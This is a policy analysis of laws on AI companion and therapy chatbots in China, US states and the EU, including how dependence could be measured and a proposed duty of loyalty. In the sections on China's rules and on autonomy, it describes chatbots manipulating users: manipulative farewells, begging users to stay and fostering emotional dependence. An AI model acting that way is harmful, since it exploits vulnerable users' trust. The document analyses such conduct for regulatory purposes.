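The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. American cases influenced the measures. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese policy discussions often cited the Character.AI case, and an influential Chinese safety framework had already listed addiction to humanlike AI as a risk in September 2025.

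The Measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service bots and educational tools are exempt only if they involve no such interaction. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, ask what worries regulators once AI is no longer just a tool and begins to keep people company as a person would.

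Article 8 of China's AI companion rules contains the central ban. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of all 32 articles, renders it as a ban on excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. In this translation the three seem to form a single sequence, so a regulator might have to prove all of them. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* instead treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives. If all three are required, the ban might not protect someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot but still sees friends. Article 10 may cover that person, since it separately forbids companies to make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

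Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any other humanlike service. Companies must provide a mode for minors in which parents can see how much their child uses the service, block particular characters and limit spending.

If a user becomes extremely distressed, the service must respond with calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If the company finds that a user's life is in danger or that they face a serious financial loss, it must step in and contact their guardian or emergency contact. Users must provide these details when they register.

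When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. This rule would outlaw the manipulative farewells in the Harvard audit. Users must be able to copy and delete their chats. Companies can't give those chats to a third party or train models on sensitive personal information in them without consent, unless other laws allow it. They must announce a shutdown in advance or, if that is impossible, promptly. They must also have a complaints channel with deadlines for replying.

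These duties do less to help users move a companion to another service. Yuan and colleagues point out that the Measures set no minimum notice period and don't require a file format that other services could use.

In China, a company must assess its service's safety before launch, when it adds features, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check the paperwork before listing the app. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), fines start at 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) and reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. These fines are small for a company the size of ByteDance, but regulators can also order it to stop offering the service.

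### What changed in China

Caixin Global (2026) reports that the rules prompted Alibaba and ByteDance to disable the persona features in their chatbots. Yuan and colleagues are more cautious about the cause, because the timing alone doesn't prove that the rules led to the companies' decision. Other apps kept their companions but restricted them. Xingye's minor mode, for example, asked for a guardian's details, offered fewer characters and was unavailable between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

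Several of the remaining apps reported an influx of users and began requiring identity checks, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Just Security notes that a child can get around these checks by registering with an adult's identity or phone number, and that ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang tells users only that it "may" verify their age. Some users also complained that apps had put them in minor mode without explanation.

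This evidence shows what companies did to their products. It is unknown whether anyone in China is less dependent on a chatbot as a result, and the closures make it harder to find out. People who lost a companion in July may have turned to friends, or to a smaller app that regulators watch less closely.

### Companion laws in the American states

New York's law defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

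California's SB 243 is broader. It covers systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Operators must publish their crisis protocol. They must also take measures to keep companions from producing sexually explicit images for known minors or telling those minors to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

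California's SB 243 lets people sue over a missing crisis protocol but gives them no claim for becoming dependent. An early version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

Most of the newer laws restore something like it, but only for minors. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws. Hawaii's is already in force, as are New York's and California's. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

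All of the laws except New York's and Rhode Island's give minors extra protection. Companies generally have to take reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards such as points for longer use, and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking an adult for help. According to Just Security, Oregon's and Washington's laws also list messages in which a chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it.

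Connecticut goes further by barring a company from offering a companion to minors if it can reasonably foresee that the system is capable of certain harmful interactions. Because a language model can produce almost anything, a cautious company might exclude minors altogether. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar test because he feared it would amount to a total ban.

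All twelve states require a crisis protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and some extend it to eating disorders or violence against others. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number. Lawyers in the Raine case are arguing over almost the same situation.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, which compares China's draft with the New York and California laws, Fudan University researcher 辛 (2026) argues that American law presupposes that AI is a neutral tool. In this view, users decide what kind of relationship to have with it and bear the consequences, and the law intervenes only in extremes such as suicide. That is a fair description of how the two states treat adults, but it fits the newer rules for minors less well.

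### Laws on AI therapy

Other states regulate AI used as a therapist rather than as a companion. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars anyone from providing or offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists can use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients therapeutically. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

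Nevada bars companies from representing that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but limits advertising in them and the sale of what users tell them. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight such laws, including new ones in Delaware, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies from using titles or phrases, in advertising or in the chatbot itself, that suggest a licensed person is providing the care.

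The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who downloaded the mental health app Ash saw a message urging them to email their legislators. Ash's maker, which later addressed the FDA's advisers, complained that the state had banned apps like Ash but left the chatbots it meant to regulate free to cause harm.

The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its argument has some merit. A rule that depends on whether a product offers therapy applies most clearly to products built for treatment, which have the best evidence of benefit, and least clearly to a companion app that never mentions therapy. Banning false claims of holding a licence is easier to defend because it removes a reason for misplaced trust while keeping the product available.

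### Federal and European proposals

In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. In the summer of 2026, Just Security still described American law on companions as a patchwork of state laws and called for a federal law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

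In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. Just Security found that nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

State enforcement has mostly relied on older law. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 used their laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices. Three of them, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, have AI companion laws that aren't yet in force. Calvert (2026) suggests in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that Florida's earlier suit against OpenAI also signals to legislators which alleged problems might deserve their own statute.

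The European Union has no law specifically on AI companions. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, either by using manipulative techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. The ban might cover a companion that pressured a lonely pensioner into spending her savings, but probably not one that she simply came to need every evening.

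In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree, but its resolution isn't binding. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the end of 2026. The act would address manipulative and addictive design in consumer products. So far, European regulators have had to use other laws. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites the case as a warning about weak age checks.

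### What brings a chatbot under each law

These laws apply for different reasons, and some combine several.

| Trigger | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The product's purpose | Illinois's therapy law | A licensed professional must conduct the therapy |
| Humanlike features | California's SB 243 | The operator needs a crisis protocol |
| The user's age | Oregon's and Washington's companion laws | The company must prevent certain manipulative tactics |
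| Signs of dependence | Article 18 of China's Measures | The service must show a prominent reminder that it is AI |

Suppose an accountant starts using a general-purpose AI assistant for spreadsheets. After his divorce, he names it and talks to it every evening about his marriage. By winter, he has stopped answering his sister's calls.

Illinois's therapy law probably doesn't help him, because the maker never offered therapy and complaining about a divorce isn't obviously treatment. New York's definition is similarly weak because it excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help. These tests, like intended use in device law, depend heavily on what the maker intended.

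California's definition fits him better. The assistant can evidently meet his social needs, and the productivity exemption covers only bots used solely for productivity. But a company could dispute this for years. Shi and colleagues want the law to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unambiguously. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska come closer, since their laws cover any bot that simulates human conversation, apart from specific exemptions.

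*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

A test based on features also has to cover features that the user adds. In Borges and Gill's account, for example, an engineer himself gave Claude the humanlike features of the assistant Liv. The Chinese legal paper *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which might help in such cases. The company that supplies a model can test its general behaviour, while whoever turns it into a character can control the character.

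Age rules don't protect the accountant. If he were fifteen, most of the state laws would, provided the assistant counted as a companion and the company knew, or had reason to know, his age. 董 and 汪 also criticise the Chinese Measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and want them to consider users' mental state. For example, a recently divorced forty-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful seventy-year-old.

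China's rule on signs of dependence fits his case best, but it applies only to services that the Measures cover. His evening conversations could bring the assistant under them, because work assistants lose their exemption when they involve continuing emotional interaction. In practice, Just Security observes that China's biggest companies removed custom personas and left their general assistants unchanged, so a user in Beijing might have lost the named character but kept confiding in the general assistant.

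None of the four triggers works for him by itself. It would make more sense for the law to cover every chatbot that can hold an open-ended personal conversation and impose a few basic duties, such as handling a crisis properly and letting people leave. Heavier duties, such as testing for dependence, could be based on how many people actually confide in the product. Companies can estimate that number, as Anthropic did for Claude.

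### Whether anyone can measure "inducing dependence"

China's Measures don't define emotional dependence or specify how much catering to users is excessive. Companies must include users' hours in their safety assessments, but, as Just Security points out, dependence isn't a separate category in those assessments. Hours are a poor measure of dependence, because someone can use a chatbot all day for work without depending on it emotionally.

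Existing questionnaires can measure dependence in a group of users. Proving that an assistant is "inducing" it is harder. The accountant was lonely before he confided in the assistant, and no questionnaire can establish how he would have felt with a different assistant.

A company can answer that question for its users as a whole with a randomised trial like the British experiment on warmth. A regulator could ask the company how many more people become dependent on one version of its chatbot than on another.

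The law could then define inducing dependence as choosing a design that causes substantially more dependence than a practical alternative would. Regulators would still have to decide how much dependence is too much and how much benefit could justify it, as they do with medicines. They would need to publish the threshold so that companies know the limit.

Laws that list specific tactics are simpler to enforce day to day. An inspector can check whether a chatbot keeps talking after the user says goodbye, or awards points for daily visits, without measuring anyone's feelings. But companies can invent new tactics faster than legislators can list them, so these laws also need a broader test for unlisted tactics.

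Shi and colleagues want regulation to cover a person's use of AI over time instead of single sessions. They would have companies warn new users that getting emotional support from AI may change whom they turn to for it, and notify users when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. They also propose independent audits and want companies to stop using engagement measures to judge emotional conversations. Audits and different incentives seem more promising than more notices to users.

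The proposal to cap memory in emotional conversations is weaker. In the British experiment, memory mostly did not affect attachment over a month, and a cap would make the system worse at keeping track of whether a user had mentioned suicide the week before.

### Objections

American companies can challenge many of these rules as restrictions on speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, and a company could cite that decision against a ban on virtual partners for teenagers. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, as the *Garcia* ruling showed. But rules about design are safer from these challenges than rules about messages. A ban on awarding points for longer sessions, for example, applies regardless of what the user is discussing.

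China's Measures also show why people worry about letting a government regulate these relationships. The article that bans inducing dependence begins with a long list of political prohibitions, including one on content that goes against "socialist core values". A legislature can adopt the ban on inducing dependence without the political prohibitions, but a regulator that supervises what companions may tell people in private could still use that power for purposes other than users' wellbeing.

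Another objection is that adults should choose their own relationships. Fortune (2026) quotes Yolanda Ma, an AI governance expert, who places the Chinese rules in a tradition of paternalistic regulation meant to pre-empt problems. Some RedNote users in Yuan and colleagues' study appealed to adult autonomy and argued that the restrictions were disproportionate to the risk. They suggested more targeted safeguards instead of complete withdrawal.

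The objection based on autonomy has some merit, but autonomy also supports some of the rules. A man who wants to stop talking at midnight but stays until two because the character begs him to isn't doing what he chose. Rules against making it hard for him to leave still let him come back the next evening.

Restrictions could also take support away from people who have little else. In the survey of older people in Guangzhou, those who used AI for companionship were less lonely, though the survey couldn't establish why. China's regulators seem aware of this, because the Measures encourage companionship services for older people. The danger comes from penalties that make it safer for a company to refuse personal conversations altogether. A legislature could reduce that danger by protecting companies that test their products and fix the problems they find, and by penalising harmful designs instead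 of every bad outcome.

Monitoring is the hardest problem, because a company can't warn someone who seems dependent, or call an emergency contact, without analysing what that person writes. China's system also ties the conversation to an account with a named contact. People often confide in a chatbot because nobody they know will find out, and a woman who is afraid of her husband may not want the company to call him.

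Software can do some of this analysis without a person reading the chats, and the law can forbid the company to use the results for anything else. But the software will make mistakes, and a false alarm could do a lot of harm if it leads the company to call someone's family. The law should therefore demand much stronger evidence before a company contacts anyone than before it shows the user a pop-up, which does little harm if it is mistaken. Bans on manipulative design avoid most of this problem, because a regulator can test the product with invented users.

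### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would regulate the company's conflict of interest directly. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose barring companies from designing technology or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them with their information. Lawyers and doctors already owe a similar duty to their clients and patients. Richards and Hartzog wrote about privacy, but the idea suits chatbots well because users reveal so much to them.

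Such a duty would cover the accountant whether or not his assistant counts as a companion app. The company that makes the assistant could still charge him for it and make it pleasant to use, but the company could not use what he said about his divorce to time an offer of an expensive upgrade, or train the assistant to discourage him from calling his sister. No one would need to prove that he was dependent on the assistant, because the company would be at fault for acting against his interests.

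The duty might also survive a free-speech challenge better than rules about what chatbots say. Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that the law can restrict how professionals use their clients' confidences because their relationship is based on trust, and that some technology companies have a similar relationship with their users. The judge in the *Garcia* case found no authority for a special relationship between the company and Sewell Setzer, but a statute could create one.

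Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If a company makes money by keeping people on its platform, loyalty to users would conflict with its business model, and a vague duty might let the company look trustworthy without changing much. This is a serious problem for companion apps, whose most attached customers may be their most profitable.

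"Best interests" is also hard to apply to friendship. A loyal chatbot might encourage the accountant to see other people, but he could reasonably resent being told to do so repeatedly. Courts would do better to ask whether the company exploited his trust than whether it gave him the best possible advice.

A legislature could make the duty less vague by listing some clear breaches, such as pressuring users not to leave, selling what they confide, or using signs of distress to time a sale. The general duty would then cover tactics that nobody has thought of yet. Enforcing it would also require a regulator with access to the company's experiments and internal targets, because the accountant cannot know why his assistant asked him to stay.
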